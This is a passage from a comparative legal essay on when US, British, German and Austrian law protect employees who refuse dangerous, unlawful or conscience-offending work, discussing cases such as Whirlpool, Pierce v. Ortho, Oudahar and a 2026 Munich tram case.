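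Two maintenance workers, Virgil Deemer and Thomas Cornwell, remained worried and met the maintenance superintendent on July 7 and the safety director on July 9. They asked the director how to reach the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the agency that enforces the Act. He said they "had better stop and think" about what they were doing, but he gave them the contact details, and Deemer spoke to an OSHA official that day. On the night of July 10, their foreman told them to do their usual work on a section of the old screen, apparently in breach of the company's new rule. They refused, and the company sent them home without pay for the remaining six hours of the shift. It later put written reprimands in their files.

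The Secretary of Labor sued Whirlpool over this treatment, and the Supreme Court unanimously upheld his regulation. Justice Stewart reasoned that because Congress passed the Act to prevent deaths, it would be odd to read it as denying employees the freedom to leave a place they reasonably believe is highly dangerous when they have no other reasonable option. He also pointed out that inspectors cannot be in every workplace around the clock.

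### What an employee has to show

OSHA divides the regulation into five requirements, which *Clarification of the Work Refusal Standard under 29 CFR 1977.12(b)(2)* (Garrahan, 2016) explained to the agency's regional staff. The engineer whose extraction fan has failed would have to meet all five.

A worker who refuses a dangerous task must reasonably fear death or serious injury. A reasonable person in her position must reach the same conclusion, so disliking the smell is not enough. Deemer and Cornwell could point to a colleague's death twelve days earlier. Stewart described the danger as an "imminent" risk, but Garrahan tells investigators in a checklist that it need not be imminent. The difference could matter to someone working with a chemical that damages the lungs over months.

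She must also refuse in good faith, so fear of the fumes has to be her real reason, and she must have no reasonable alternative. Investigators look for a different task she could have done, or an easy way to do the same task safely, such as wearing a suitable respirator that was hanging by the door.

The worker must also have too little time to go through the authorities. Garrahan found that staff had misunderstood this requirement and were rejecting complaints because the worker had never called OSHA. In one example, an employer assigned a laborer to a forklift that he said nobody had trained him to drive, and fired him about ten minutes later for refusing. In another, the power went out while a pipefitter was welding indoors, and he stopped work and eventually left. He could hardly have reported the blackout in advance. Staff should instead ask whether the worker had a reasonable opportunity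 to call and didn't use it. An engineer who discovers the broken fan on Thursday morning is much like the pipefitter, but if she has known about it since Monday, an investigator will ask why she didn't call.

Finally, where possible, she must have asked her employer to fix the problem, and the employer must not have fixed it. This should be the easiest requirement for an engineer to meet, because she can send an email and keep a copy.

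The law may protect her for sending the email even if it does not protect her refusal. Employers cannot legally punish people for raising safety concerns, and Garrahan reminded staff to investigate those complaints separately. One of her examples is a laborer whose hands became infected while he handled solid waste in what he alleged was the wrong protective equipment. He reported the infection and the equipment, raised his concerns again when he returned to the site, and lost his job for insubordination. His complaints qualified for protection, though his refusal probably did not.

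OSHA's staff needed the reminder, because about 22% of the cases that came before the agency's two review bodies in the 2014 fiscal year involved a possible misapplication of the refusal rule. Staff closed 165 complaints that year, and 138 the year after, because they judged the refusal unprotected. These made up between 3% and 4% of the section 11(c) complaints they closed administratively. The memorandum gives no figure for how many of those workers had a valid case. But the errors seem to have mostly hurt workers, so the first rejection of a refuser's complaint may be wrong.

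In Garrahan's most extreme example, a man complained of headaches, nausea and fainting after his employer introduced a new industrial chemical. The employer put him on the third shift so that nobody else would be exposed, would not ventilate the room, and told him not to wear protective equipment around other workers because it might startle them. For several months he refused to work with the chemical. After he called the manufacturer for safety information, the employer told him to train a replacement and fired him when he refused. Staff dismissed his complaint as an invalid refusal. Garrahan thought the man's two refusals and other protected acts probably needed a fuller investigation.

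She did not decide whether he could lawfully refuse to train the replacement. A conscientious objector in the weapon case can brief her substitute with a fairly clear conscience, since he does not share her objection. But here the replacement would have breathed the same chemical. Someone in this position should probably agree to explain the hazards but refuse to help put a colleague in the room until the employer fixes them.

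If an employee who made a protected refusal leaves the site without saying that she is quitting, and her employer calls it a resignation, Garrahan's staff have to treat it as a discharge. Otherwise a company could avoid the law by calling the departure a resignation.

### Pay, and the risk of being wrong

The protection does not necessarily include pay. While Congress was considering the Act, a House bill would have let workers stay away from toxic substances on full pay if their employer had not taken certain precautions within 60 days. Opponents attacked this as "strike with pay", and it did not become law. Whirlpool argued that the regulation gave workers what Congress had withheld. Stewart replied that the regulation does not require employers to pay people who refuse, and only forbids discrimination, which he defined as treating an employee less favorably than others in a similar situation.

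The reprimands were clearly discrimination under this definition, but the Supreme Court left the trial court to decide whether withholding six hours' pay was too. If a company withholds pay from anyone who misses a shift, whatever the reason, it might also be able to send the engineer with the broken fan home without pay. She would keep her job but lose Thursday's wages. The risk of losing pay could stop an hourly technician from refusing, though a salaried engineer may never notice it.

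She also acts before anyone can tell her whether the law protects her. If a court later finds that she acted unreasonably or in bad faith, her employer may fire or reprimand her. Deemer and Cornwell waited more than five and a half years for the Supreme Court's decision, and their pay was still undecided then. OSHA also cited Whirlpool over the fatal fall and proposed a $600 penalty. The commission that hears such disputes did not uphold the citation until nearly five years after the accident, and it gave the company six more months to correct the problem.

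### Refusing together

The Supreme Court noted in Whirlpool that the National Labor Relations Act, the main federal law on collective action, also protects American employees who strike as a group over safety. Workers who had walked out of a cold workshop won a case under the Act in 1962, although they did not fear for their lives.

Section 502 of the Labor Management Relations Act gives some protection to employees whose union has promised not to strike. If they stop work in good faith because conditions are "abnormally dangerous", the stoppage is not legally a strike and does not break that promise. The section covers "an employee or employees", so a single engineer can use it. It helps most in workplaces with a union agreement, which many engineers don't have.

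A team of engineers without a union could therefore walk out over the failed fan with less evidence than one engineer would need under the OSHA regulation. They would have to stop all work, though, because refusing only the reactor test could count as a partial strike.

British judges have been less willing to protect employees who act as a group. In *Balfour Kilpatrick v Acheson* (2003), employees refused to return to work because they believed the conditions were hazardous. The Employment Appeal Tribunal, which hears appeals from employment tribunals, decided that industrial action was not a "reasonable means" of raising a safety concern. A British engineer is probably better off raising a safety concern individually.

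### Danger to people outside the workplace

The OSHA regulation covers only employees who would otherwise expose themselves to the danger, so it does not protect an engineer who refuses to run a reaction because she thinks it could send a toxic cloud over the town without endangering her.

Congress has given some transport workers more protection. According to OSHA's *Protection for Refusal to Perform Tasks*, truck drivers may refuse to operate a commercial vehicle if they reasonably fear that its condition could seriously injure them or the public. Seamen may refuse duties that they reasonably expect to cause serious injury to themselves, other seamen or the public. Both must first ask the employer to correct the problem. A driver who doubts the brakes on a plant's tanker can therefore refuse to drive it because it might injure people in the town. An engineer who doubts the safety of the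 plant's reactor cannot use the same law, even though a mistake there might hurt far more people.

British employees have a broader right. Under section 100 of the *Employment Rights Act 1996*, a dismissal is automatically unfair if the main reason for it is that the employee took "appropriate steps to protect himself or other persons" from a danger he reasonably believed to be serious and imminent. The section also protects employees who leave a dangerous workplace, or refuse to return to it, when they could not reasonably have been expected to avert the danger.

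In *Masiak v City Restaurants* (1999), a chef who had worked for a restaurant for just over a month refused to cook partially defrosted chicken because he thought it could make customers ill, and left. The restaurant argued that "other persons" in the Act meant only its employees. *Harvest Press Limited v McCaffrey*, by the law firm Thompsons, reports that an employment tribunal agreed but the Employment Appeal Tribunal did not. The appeal tribunal found no such limit in the Act or in the European directive behind it, and sent the case back for a new hearing without deciding whether the chef had good reason to worry about the chicken.

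The reactor engineer could make the same argument, since the people in the town are as much "other persons" as diners are. She would have more difficulty with the word "imminent", although she could reasonably call the danger immediate if her manager told her to start the test now. An engineer designing a valve for a plant that will open in two years would struggle to do so, however bad the valve is. Much engineering work is like this, because any harm would occur long after someone could have refused the task.

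The law also does not specify how likely the harm must be. If the engineer can support her estimate of 1 in 200 with sound calculations, a tribunal might find her belief reasonable without deciding that she was right.

### When the manager disagrees about the danger

Managers usually believe that the work they order is safe, so employees would have very little protection if that belief were enough to defeat a claim. Khaled Oudahar's case tested whether it was. He was a chef at a London health club, and one morning in November 2008 maintenance work in the kitchen was unfinished. His manager asked him three times to mop behind the fryers, and he refused each time. He later explained that there were loose electric wires there. The maintenance manager told the company's investigator that the area was safe and that Oudahar had not mentioned any danger. The company believed the maintenance manager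 and dismissed Oudahar, partly for disobeying an instruction and partly over food hygiene.

The employment tribunal rejected his claim because the company had genuinely concluded that safety was not the issue. The appeal judges disagreed in *Oudahar v Esporta Group Ltd* (Employment Cases Update). They held that it is irrelevant whether the employer agreed about the danger. A tribunal should decide for itself whether the employee reasonably believed there was a serious and imminent danger and took appropriate steps, and if so, whether those steps were the main reason for the dismissal.

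The company's lawyer fairly objected that, on this reading, an employer could in theory break the law by firing someone who never mentioned a danger. An employer can largely avoid this by asking why an employee refused before punishing her. The judges in *Balfour Kilpatrick* thought an employer who chose not to find out would probably be liable anyway, though they did not have to decide the point.

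Under the Oudahar ruling, the safety department's figure of 1 in 100,000 would be evidence that the engineer's belief was unreasonable, but her manager's preference for that figure would not settle the case.

Section 100 also requires tribunals to judge the steps an employee took by all the circumstances, including what she knew and the advice and facilities available to her. In *Francesco Accattatis v Fortuna Group (London) Limited* (2024), an Employment Appeal Tribunal judge found that a tribunal had wrongly failed to apply this test. Accattatis, who worked for a company selling protective equipment during the Covid-19 pandemic, had asked to work from home or go on furlough, the government's wage support scheme. The company thought he was eligible for neither, although he said the tax authority's helpline had told him that furlough was available to people who were isolating. The test probably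 favors a trained engineer who has checked her worry with a specialist, but may count against one who could easily have looked up the answer.

His case also shows that an employer can have several motives for one dismissal. Managers had found him difficult for months, over his hours, his chair and the toilets. The managing director accepted as a "fair point" that he had dismissed Accattatis because he was close to two years' service, which would have given him full protection against unfair dismissal. Accattatis was 17 days short. The appeal judge held that when an employer has several reasons, a tribunal must decide whether the protected conduct was the principal one. An engineer who has also quarreled with her manager about everything else will find it harder to prove that her protected conduct was the principal reason.

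New employees need this protection most, and section 100 applies from their first day. Thompsons' other case concerned McCaffrey, a machine minder who had worked at a factory for less than three months. He went home during a night shift because his only colleague was threatening him. A director told him he had resigned by walking out. The employers later argued that "danger" meant danger from the workplace and not from a co-worker, but McCaffrey won at the tribunal and on appeal.

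Not every fear of danger qualifies for protection. In *Rodgers v Leeds Laser Cutting Limited* (2022), the appeal judge upheld a tribunal's finding that it was not automatically unfair to dismiss an employee who stayed away from work because of the pandemic. Section 100 also allows an employer to defend a dismissal by showing that the employee's steps were so negligent that a reasonable employer might have dismissed her for them. For example, she might try to stop a reaction by shutting off the cooling water, and make it run away faster.

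Section 100 protects only employees, and only against dismissal. Section 44 protects them from lesser punishments. According to Crossland Solicitors' *'Workers' to benefit from health and safety detriment protection*, a 2020 court ruling led the government to extend section 44's protection to people on looser contracts who are workers but not employees. The wording of section 100 that the judges applied to Oudahar in 2011 was still in force in July 2026.

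Britain wrote these rules to comply with a 1989 European health and safety directive, 89/391. Article 8 forbids employers from disadvantaging workers who leave their posts because of serious, imminent and unavoidable danger. Because it bans any disadvantage, it seems more generous than the American rule as Stewart describes it, and it might cover lost pay. The directive sets a minimum, so member states may protect workers further.

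### New Jersey's broader test

The closest American match to the British right is New Jersey's Conscientious Employee Protection Act. FindLaw's *New Jersey Supreme Court Holds That Employee’s Termination For Refusing To Enter* quotes a provision that bars employers from retaliating against an employee who "objects to, or refuses to participate in" an activity she reasonably believes is incompatible with "a clear mandate of public policy" on public health, safety, welfare or the environment.

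The provision does not require imminent danger. The engineer with the bad valve could use it two years before the plant opens, and so could someone who objects to a slow leak into a river. But the engineer does need the clear mandate. Her own estimate of 1 in 200 would hardly qualify, though a state rule on storing or releasing the chemical might. The act therefore seems better suited to an engineer who can connect her worry to an official standard than to one worried about something regulators have not yet considered.

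New Jersey judges also want the dispute to be about more than the employee's own interests. Karol Maw had worked for Advanced Clinical Communications for about four years when it told senior staff to sign an agreement that would stop them from joining its competitors or customers for two years after leaving. She tried to negotiate, then refused to sign, and the company fired her. In 2004 the state's highest court held that the act did not cover her because her dispute was over the terms of a private contract. She could still challenge the agreement if the company tried to enforce it.

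That distinction is sensible, but engineers' disputes will sometimes fall on both sides of it. An engineer who refuses to sign off a design because the schedule gives her no time to check it is complaining about both her workload and public safety. She would do well to write to her manager about the safety problem first.

### Work that breaks the law

An engineer who refuses to run a test without a permit has a simpler argument because it doesn't depend on a prediction. In most states she can rely on the public policy exception, but judges created it and its details vary by state. Some federal laws address refusals directly.

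Railroad and transit workers show how much easier this ground can be. Under the laws that OSHA enforces, their employers may not punish them for refusing to violate a federal rule on safety or security. OSHA lists no further conditions. If a railroad worker instead refuses because of a hazard that breaks no rule, she must act in good faith with no reasonable alternative. She must also reasonably believe that there is imminent danger of death or serious injury, with too little time to remove it, and where possible she must have warned her employer. Five conditions become one if she can find the rule. (The sensible first step for anyone thinking of refusing dangerous work is therefore to check whether it is also illegal.)

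An employee may still be wrong about the law. Suppose the engineer refuses to run the test because she cannot find the permit, which is in another office. She keeps her protection if the statute protects a reasonable belief and she looked properly, but loses it if the statute protects only refusals of work that really is unlawful. According to OSHA's summary, seven of the laws it enforces protect employees who reasonably believe that a task would violate those laws. The summary's wording for truck drivers is stricter, at least on paper, because it covers a refusal to drive when driving "would violate" a federal rule. Truck drivers must also have asked the employer to correct the problem.

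Protecting an employee who reasonably believes the work is unlawful seems better for both sides than requiring her to be right. If she had to be right, she would need a lawyer before she could safely decline a task. An employer whose permit is in order can quickly clear up a misunderstanding by showing it to her, and if she still refuses, her belief is no longer reasonable.

### Refusing a task and stopping the work

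Most of these laws let an employee refuse a task but not stop the work. Stewart stressed that the men at Whirlpool had no power to order repairs or to clear the area of other people. Congress had refused to let even federal officials shut part of a plant for a few days, after opponents raised fears about the harm officials could do to a business without a judge's approval. If an inspector finds an imminent danger, the Secretary of Labor has to ask a court to intervene.

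Some employers and regulators go further with stop-work authority, a rule or policy that lets any worker halt an operation that she thinks is dangerous. It is useful when a substitute would face the same danger. If the engineer merely declines to use the reactor with the broken fan, someone else may run it an hour later and breathe the fumes, which she could prevent by stopping the test. A mistaken worker can stop a safe operation for everybody, but an employer can limit the disruption by having someone qualified check quickly for a hazard and restart the work if there is none.

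In a few cases, the law protects a worker's refusal to approve something unsafe. Railroad and transit workers may refuse to authorize the use of safety-related equipment, track or structures that present an imminent hazard, under the same conditions that apply when they refuse to work because of a hazard. A worker who will not approve a damaged stretch of track has a veto that Congress has protected, similar to the one Robert Lund had over the Challenger launch.

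Article 8 of the European directive also requires employers to make sure that workers can act against serious and imminent danger when they cannot reach their immediate superior. The British section does not mention the superior, and its phrase "appropriate steps" could presumably cover switching off a reactor as well as declining to switch it on, as long as the worker was not negligent.

The table shows how these laws apply to the first three grounds for refusal. It omits moral objection to lawful work because none of the laws was written to cover it.

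| Law | Danger to herself or co-workers | Unlawful work | Danger to the public | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, OSHA regulation | Yes, if she would be exposed to death or serious injury | Only if it also exposes her to that danger | No | No reasonable alternative, no time to involve OSHA, and a request to the employer where possible |
| US, walkouts under federal labor law | Yes | Not as such | Not as such | A genuine stoppage, and abnormal danger if there is a no-strike promise |
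| US, truck drivers | Yes, from the vehicle's condition | Yes, if driving would break a federal vehicle safety, health or security rule | Yes | A request to the employer to correct the problem |
| US, seamen | Yes | Not as such | Yes | A reasonable fear of serious injury and a request for correction |
| US, railroad and transit workers | Yes, if death or serious injury is imminent | Yes, if the task would break a federal safety or security rule | Possibly, since OSHA's summary does not limit whose injury counts | For hazards, no reasonable alternative and a warning to the employer where possible |
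| New Jersey, Conscientious Employee Protection Act | If public policy on health or safety is at stake | If it conflicts with such a policy | Yes, on the same condition | A reasonable belief and a clear mandate of public policy |
| Most US states, public policy exception | Depends on the state's laws | Yes | Usually only if a constitution or statute expresses the policy | Varies by state |
| Britain, Employment Rights Act, section 100 | Yes | Only if it is also dangerous | Yes, since *Masiak* | A reasonable belief in serious and imminent danger, and appropriate steps |

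## What the law protects when the objection is one of conscience

An engineer who refuses to help make a weapon needs a general rule protecting moral objections to lawful tasks, unless a conscience clause covers her work. American judges have been reluctant to create such a rule for at-will employees. German judges have applied one for decades, although it protects fewer people than it first appears to. The leading case in each country concerns medical researchers who refused to work on a drug.

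### Dr. Pierce and the saccharin

*Pierce v. Ortho Pharmaceutical Corp* (1980), decided by the Supreme Court of New Jersey, concerned Grace Pierce, a physician who joined the drug company Ortho in 1971 and became one of its research directors in 1973. She had signed only a secrecy agreement, so she was an at-will employee. In the spring of 1975 she was the only medical doctor on a team developing loperamide, a liquid drug for diarrhea in infants, children and elderly people. The proposed formula contained saccharin, a sweetener whose safety doctors disputed. The team agreed that the formula was unsuitable for the United States, and a version with less saccharin might have been ready in about three months. But by late March everyone except Pierce had decided to go ahead with the original formula, apparently because the marketing division had told them to.

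Going ahead meant asking the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for permission to test the drug on people. Pierce sent the team a memorandum of disagreement in April. In May she told her supervisor, Samuel Pasquale, that continuing the work would violate the Hippocratic oath as she understood it. He took her off the project and a few days later asked her to choose others. Her salary would stay the same, but after a meeting in June she believed that the company was demoting her and that it thought her unfit for promotion. She resigned the next day and sued.

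Ortho had taken her off the drug without dismissing her, which is part of what an objector usually wants. Her complaint was about the consequences of refusing. The judges did not decide whether her resignation ruled out a claim. They assumed in her favor that Ortho had ended her employment solely because of the dispute over loperamide.

Six of the seven judges still decided against her, but in the same judgment they adopted the public policy exception for New Jersey, which lets employees sue over a dismissal "contrary to a clear mandate of public policy." The mandate can come from legislation, regulations, court or agency decisions, and sometimes a professional code of ethics. A code that serves only the profession's own interests would probably not be enough, and neither would a regulation about technical matters. The exclusion of technical regulations should worry engineers, because some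 of them, such as rules on the wall thickness of pressure vessels, protect people's lives.

Justice Pollock, writing for the majority, accepted that professionals have a special duty to follow their codes, which may require them to refuse an employer's instructions. His example, taken from a law review article, was an engineer who would lose his job unless he falsified his data or approved a product that did not meet its specifications. But he thought an employee should not be able to stop her employer's business because a decision offends her personal morals.

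### Why she lost

Pierce's candor did much to weaken her case. She testified that she did not know whether the formula was unsafe, only that saccharin was controversial, and she accepted that Pasquale was entitled to his opinion. Her lawyer conceded that they would not ask a jury to decide whether the formula was dangerous. She relied on the oath's instruction to doctors never to do harm to anyone, which the majority thought too general to forbid research that involved no human subjects. Ortho had not yet applied to the FDA, which would have had 30 days to withhold approval, so in the majority's view she could not have harmed anybody by continuing. Pollock thought the case would have been very different if the FDA had refused permission and Ortho had insisted on testing the drug anyway.

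He also feared "chaos" if a single doctor's conscience could decide whether a project went on. He added that nothing in the opinion restricted an employee's right to refuse work she believed unethical. But that right did not prevent Ortho from firing Pierce for refusing to work on the drug.

Justice Pashman, the one dissenter, agreed with the new rule but thought the majority had applied it badly. He listed four sets of ethical guidelines that Pierce might have used: the Declaration of Helsinki on medical experiments, its 1975 revision, the American Medical Association's guidelines and the Nuremberg Code. She might also have used a state law that let the medical board revoke a doctor's license for gross malpractice. Pierce had not named any of these in court, but she had drafted her claim before the court announced the rule that required it. Pashman wanted a trial where she could try to prove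 her case under that rule.

He also had a good answer to the fear of chaos. Pierce had refused to work on the drug but had not tried to stop it, and Ortho had reassigned staff and carried on. The majority blurred the difference between declining a task and vetoing a project.

Pashman also objected to the timing, asking whether Pierce should have waited until the first infant was in front of her, ready for a dose with 44 times the concentration of saccharin allowed in a soft drink. The majority denied that harm must be imminent before an employee may refuse, but it relied so heavily on the FDA's future review that the denial is hard to accept. Pashman doubted that the FDA would know, as Pierce did, about the safer formula.

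The majority is more persuasive on the evidence. If a researcher can win by showing that a substance is controversial, she can win a case about nearly any new drug. But the trial Pashman wanted would at least have required Pierce to say how dangerous she thought the formula was.

### What a professional would have to show

A professional in Pierce's position would have needed a specific rule, preferably one that protects the public, and facts showing that the work she refused would break it. If her claim depended on a danger, she would also have needed evidence of that danger. Pierce's reading of her oath was not enough, even though an honest doctor could have shared it.

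The cases the majority discussed show how specific the rule has to be. An X-ray technician said she had lost her job for refusing to perform catheterizations, and a New Jersey judge let her claim proceed because it would have been illegal for a technician to do them. A nurse in Colorado refused to cut her staff's overtime because she thought it would put patients at risk. The court dismissed her case because the statute she cited contained only general principles about licensing nurses.

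An engineer who refuses to approve a design below the legal standard is in the X-ray technician's position. The engineer who fears for the town is closer to the nurse. She could cite the NSPE Code's duty to put public safety first, but that duty is about as general as the oath, and she would do better with a regulation on storing the chemical. The objector to the weapon has nothing to cite, because the profession permits her refusal without requiring it. (New Jersey's Conscientious Employee Protection Act later wrote the phrase "clear mandate of public policy" into a statute.)

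In *Warthen v. Toms River Community Memorial Hospital* (1985), five years after Pierce lost, a New Jersey appeals court ruled against a nurse even though her professional code covered her refusal. She had refused to give dialysis to a terminally ill patient, whose earlier treatment she had had to stop when his heart failed and he bled internally. She told the hospital that she had moral, medical and philosophical objections. It gave her other work at first, but later assigned her to him again and dismissed her when she refused. The nurses' code allowed a nurse to withdraw if she was personally opposed to the care in a particular case. The court held that this provision did not express public policy because it protected nurses and not the public.

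This reasoning disadvantages conscientious objectors, because a provision that lets a professional follow her own conscience will nearly always seem to benefit the professional. It makes a code useful to an employee who has a duty to refuse, but of very little use to one who merely has permission.

But the judges also worried that patients couldn't count on being treated, and that a hospital couldn't run a dialysis unit, if the staff decided case by case which patients should live longer. Those worries apply much less to a reactor test, and even less where the employer has already found a substitute once without trouble.

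### Germany starts from the employee's conscience

In the German case, decided by the Federal Labor Court on May 24, 1989, doctors at a pharmaceutical company are usually described as having refused to help develop an anti-nausea drug. The drug could also have relieved radiation sickness, and they feared that it would make nuclear war easier to fight. Kort (1990), in *Anmerkung zum Urteil des BAG vom 24.05.1989*, discusses it as a case about decisions of conscience and protection against dismissal. Pierce thought the formula might hurt the patients who took it, whereas the German doctors objected only to what armies might do with the drug, so their position was roughly that of the weapons engineer.

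German employers, like American ones, may decide what an employee does within her contract, but they must use this power reasonably. Judges interpret that requirement in light of the freedom of conscience protected by the Basic Law, Germany's constitution. The Federal Labor Court concluded that an employer may not assign work that creates a conflict of conscience for an employee if the employer can avoid it. The employer should give her other work if there is any she can do. If there is none, it may dismiss her for being unable to do the job, but not for misconduct.

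The court used the same approach in 2011 in the case of a Muslim shop worker whose employer dismissed him without notice after he refused to handle alcohol. According to GÖRG's *Newsletter Personal und Arbeit* (2011), a law firm's bulletin, the judges sent the case back to the regional labor court to establish more of the facts. A court in that position needs to know what the employee objects to. He may refuse to sell alcohol but be willing to stock shelves with it, or refuse to touch the bottles but be willing to work the till. The employer can't look for other work for him until it knows which tasks he objects to.

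In *Verpflichtung eines Arbeitnehmers zum Fahren einer "Bundeswehrtram"* (2026), the Munich labor court (ArbG München) set out how judges now apply these decisions. The employee must tell the employer about the conflict and describe it concretely enough to leave no doubt about which duties it affects. A decision of conscience is a serious moral decision, made in terms of good and evil, that the person feels bound by and could not act against without real distress. If a judge is satisfied that the employee has such a conflict, the judge may not ask whether the employee's moral reasons are good.

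The judge then balances her freedom of conscience against the employer's freedom to run a business, which the Basic Law also protects. He considers how deeply the work intrudes on her conscience and how likely the conflict is to happen again. He also considers that both sides accepted some limits on their freedom when they signed the contract. The contract would probably count against an engineer hired by an arms manufacturer, but less so against one whose employer took its first defense contract years after hiring her.

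### The tram with the army advertisement

The Munich case concerned a man who had driven trams since 2016 for a company with about 650 tram drivers. He had been a recognized conscientious objector to military service since 1993. In August 2024 the company covered one tram in army camouflage with a recruiting slogan, roughly "Do what really counts". In January 2025 he and two colleagues wrote to management that their consciences would not let them drive it. The company replied that everyone had to drive the tram assigned to them.

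On May 30, 2025, the driver's roster put him on the army tram. He took it over and radioed the dispatcher that he did not want to drive it, and the company swapped the vehicle at the terminus. Three weeks later, the company gave him a written admonition. He sued to have it removed from his file, and the company counterclaimed for a declaration that he had to drive the tram. The two sides settled the admonition dispute, leaving the judges with only the counterclaim.

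The judges believed him. They noted that he had gone to the management early and asked for a practical solution, and that even the company did not doubt his pacifism. But they thought driving the tram was only at the edge of his protected freedom of conscience. Armed service, in which he might have to shoot people, was at the center, and the further the work was from that, the less weight they gave the objection. This resembles Sulmasy and Brock's view that complicity comes in degrees, except that here a judge decides the degree. An engineer who designs a warhead would be nearer the center than a tram driver, but one who maintains the heating in the design office would not.

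The judges accepted that the company could manage to roster one man around one tram, but they worried that it would have to do the same for everybody. Two other drivers had already objected, and more of the company's roughly 5,000 employees might refuse to drive or repair vehicles because of their advertising. The judges also gave a lot of weight to how rarely he was assigned to the tram, which had happened once in a year and three quarters. They declared that he had to drive it, and he has appealed.

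The reasoning on rarity is weak. The judges measured the driver's burden by how often he was actually assigned the tram, but the company's by a check it would have to make practically every day. The company could have swapped vehicles when the problem came up, as it did in May 2025. If all three objectors were assigned the tram as often as he was, it would have to arrange about three swaps in 21 months. Even with a hundred objectors, it would need roughly one a week. That might be a nuisance, but the company had only three objectors at the time, and it was the court that predicted there would be so many.

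The rule also has an awkward result for an engineer who objects to a task she is rarely assigned. If her employer asks her to run one weapons test in two years, a judge may find the intrusion too small to matter. If the tests come every week, the intrusion is serious, but her employer may have less other work to give her.

### Limits on conscience

Austria's Supreme Court has taken a narrower view. In OGH (1991), it left open whether employees have any right to refuse work on grounds of conscience. It held that any such right would cover only inescapable commands of conscience that grip a person's whole personality, not subjective views about the political order and social justice. The tram driver might pass this test, since he had been a pacifist for over thirty years, but a programmer who thinks that her government buys too many missiles would not.

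Moral and political objections are harder to separate than the Austrian judges suggest, because most people who think a weapon immoral also have opinions about the government that orders it. Witschen's *Restriktive Auslegungen des Rechts auf Gewissensfreiheit* draws a better line, between people who want to keep their own conduct clean and people who want conscience to give them a say in policy, such as pacifists who withhold the part of their taxes that would go to the military. He argues that conscience has authority only over oneself. On this view, an engineer can refuse to work on a test on grounds of conscience, but she needs another argument to demand that the company cancel it.

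According to Witschen, the German guarantee is unusually strong as written, because the Basic Law calls freedom of conscience inviolable and does not let ordinary legislation limit it. But courts have rarely applied it except to objections to military service. Some lawyers fear that a broad reading would end in anarchy, much as Pollock feared chaos. Witschen replies that they should check whether this happens. He considers the danger small when objectors suffer serious consequences for refusing, or when their beliefs are so unusual that few others will share them. He does not mention that the objections that spread are often the ones worth hearing, but he does say that refusals can draw attention to a wrong and eventually change the law.

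In June 2005 Germany's Federal Administrative Court ruled in favor of an army major who had refused to keep working on military software because he thought it might support the war in Iraq. Hebeler, in *Der Widerstreit von Gehorsamspflicht und Gewissensfreiheit des Soldaten*, calls it the first decision to accept that an order may not bind a soldier if obeying it would be incompatible with his freedom of conscience. A software engineer in a private company has never promised to obey orders as a soldier has, so her claim to refuse similar work should be at least as strong, unless the software is her employer's whole business.

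In *Das Gewissen der Metallfabrikanten und die Abtreibung* (1989), Germany's Federal Constitutional Court held that the Basic Law does not protect freedom of conscience for legal persons such as companies. It refused to take up a complaint from a metal firm that objected to a law requiring it to keep paying employees during absences for lawful abortions. Pollock was more sympathetic to employers, writing that an employee who answers a call of conscience should recognize that her colleagues and her employer "might heed a different call."

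### Beliefs that count as religion, or as philosophy

American employees are also protected by laws against discrimination. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 requires employers with at least 15 employees to accommodate an employee's religious practice unless this would cause "undue hardship". The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces the law, counts moral or ethical beliefs as religious if a person holds them with the strength of traditional religious views, but it does not count political opinions or personal preferences. The agency took this standard from Supreme Court cases about conscripts who opposed war without any conventional belief in God.

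A secular engineer who regards all killing as wrong therefore has a reasonable claim to accommodation. An engineer who objects to one arms deal because she thinks the buyer will lose the war does not have a reasonable claim, and neither does the engineer who fears for the town, because her objection rests on a prediction, her estimate of 1 in 200.

For decades the duty to accommodate gave employees little protection, because courts read a 1977 Supreme Court decision as excusing employers from anything beyond a trivial cost. That changed with *Groff v. DeJoy* (2023). Gerald Groff, a mail carrier and evangelical Christian, would not work on Sundays, and the Postal Service disciplined him for missing Sunday shifts until he resigned. The Supreme Court unanimously held that an employer must show that an accommodation would impose a substantial burden in the overall context of its business. Effects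 on colleagues count only if they in turn affect the business, and colleagues' dislike of someone's religion does not count. The justices left a lower court to decide whether the Postal Service had met this standard.

After *Groff*, a company with 200 engineers would struggle to show a substantial burden if one of them refused to run weapons tests and a colleague could take them over. A firm of 15 people that depends on a single defense contract could show one much more easily. Resentment in the team would not be enough by itself, although it might become relevant if the willing engineers started to leave.

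British law protects a wider range of beliefs, at least on its face. The Equality Act 2010 covers any religious or philosophical belief. The test for which beliefs qualify comes from *Grainger plc v Nicholson* (2009), in which a property company's former head of sustainability claimed he had been made redundant because of his beliefs about climate change. The Employment Appeal Tribunal held that such beliefs could qualify. The employee must genuinely hold the belief, and it must be more than an opinion based on the present state of information. It must also concern a weighty and substantial aspect of human life, be reasonably cogent, serious and coherent, and be worthy of respect in a democratic society without conflicting with other people's fundamental rights.

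Pacifism should easily pass the British test. The engineer's estimate of the risk to the town does not, because a belief must be more than an opinion based on current information. Title VII excludes her estimate too, but section 100 of the Employment Rights Act may protect her instead. The requirement that a belief be cogent is a bigger departure from German law, under which a judge may not weigh the employee's moral reasons at all.

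However, British employers have no general duty to accommodate beliefs. An employee usually has to argue that a rule applied to everyone, such as "engineers run the tests they are given", puts people with her belief at a disadvantage. The employer wins if the rule is a proportionate way of achieving a legitimate aim. The result may often resemble that of a German balancing exercise, but she has to show a disadvantage to people who share her belief, which is awkward if her belief is unusual.

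### What the two legal families disagree about

| Rule | What the objector must have | What the employer must do | The weapon test |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Jersey, after *Pierce* | A specific public rule that the work would violate | Nothing, unless she has one | She can be fired |
| US, Title VII | A religious belief, or a moral one held as strongly | Accommodate her unless the burden is substantial | Protected if she objects to killing as such and others can run the test |
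| Germany | A serious and concrete conflict of conscience | Weigh it, and look for other work before dismissing her | Depends on how close and frequent the work is |
| Austria | An inescapable command, if there is a right at all | Unsettled | Weak if her objection is political |
| Britain, Equality Act | A belief that passes the *Grainger* test | Justify any rule that disadvantages people who share it | Arguable, especially if a colleague is available |

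American common law and German law differ first on what makes an objection protected. To Pollock, the law protected Pierce's objection only if the public had taken her side through a legislature or a recognized code. German judges protect a conviction because the employee cannot act against it without serious distress, whether or not anyone agrees with her. The American approach gives employers more certainty and the profession a reason to write precise codes. But it doesn't protect the first person to notice something wrong with a lawful practice, because she has no text to cite.

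Legal systems also differ in what an employee gives up by taking a job. An at-will employee who refuses a task on grounds of conscience has to find an exception to her employer's power to dismiss her. In Germany, an employer can lawfully dismiss an employee for such a refusal only after considering other work for her.

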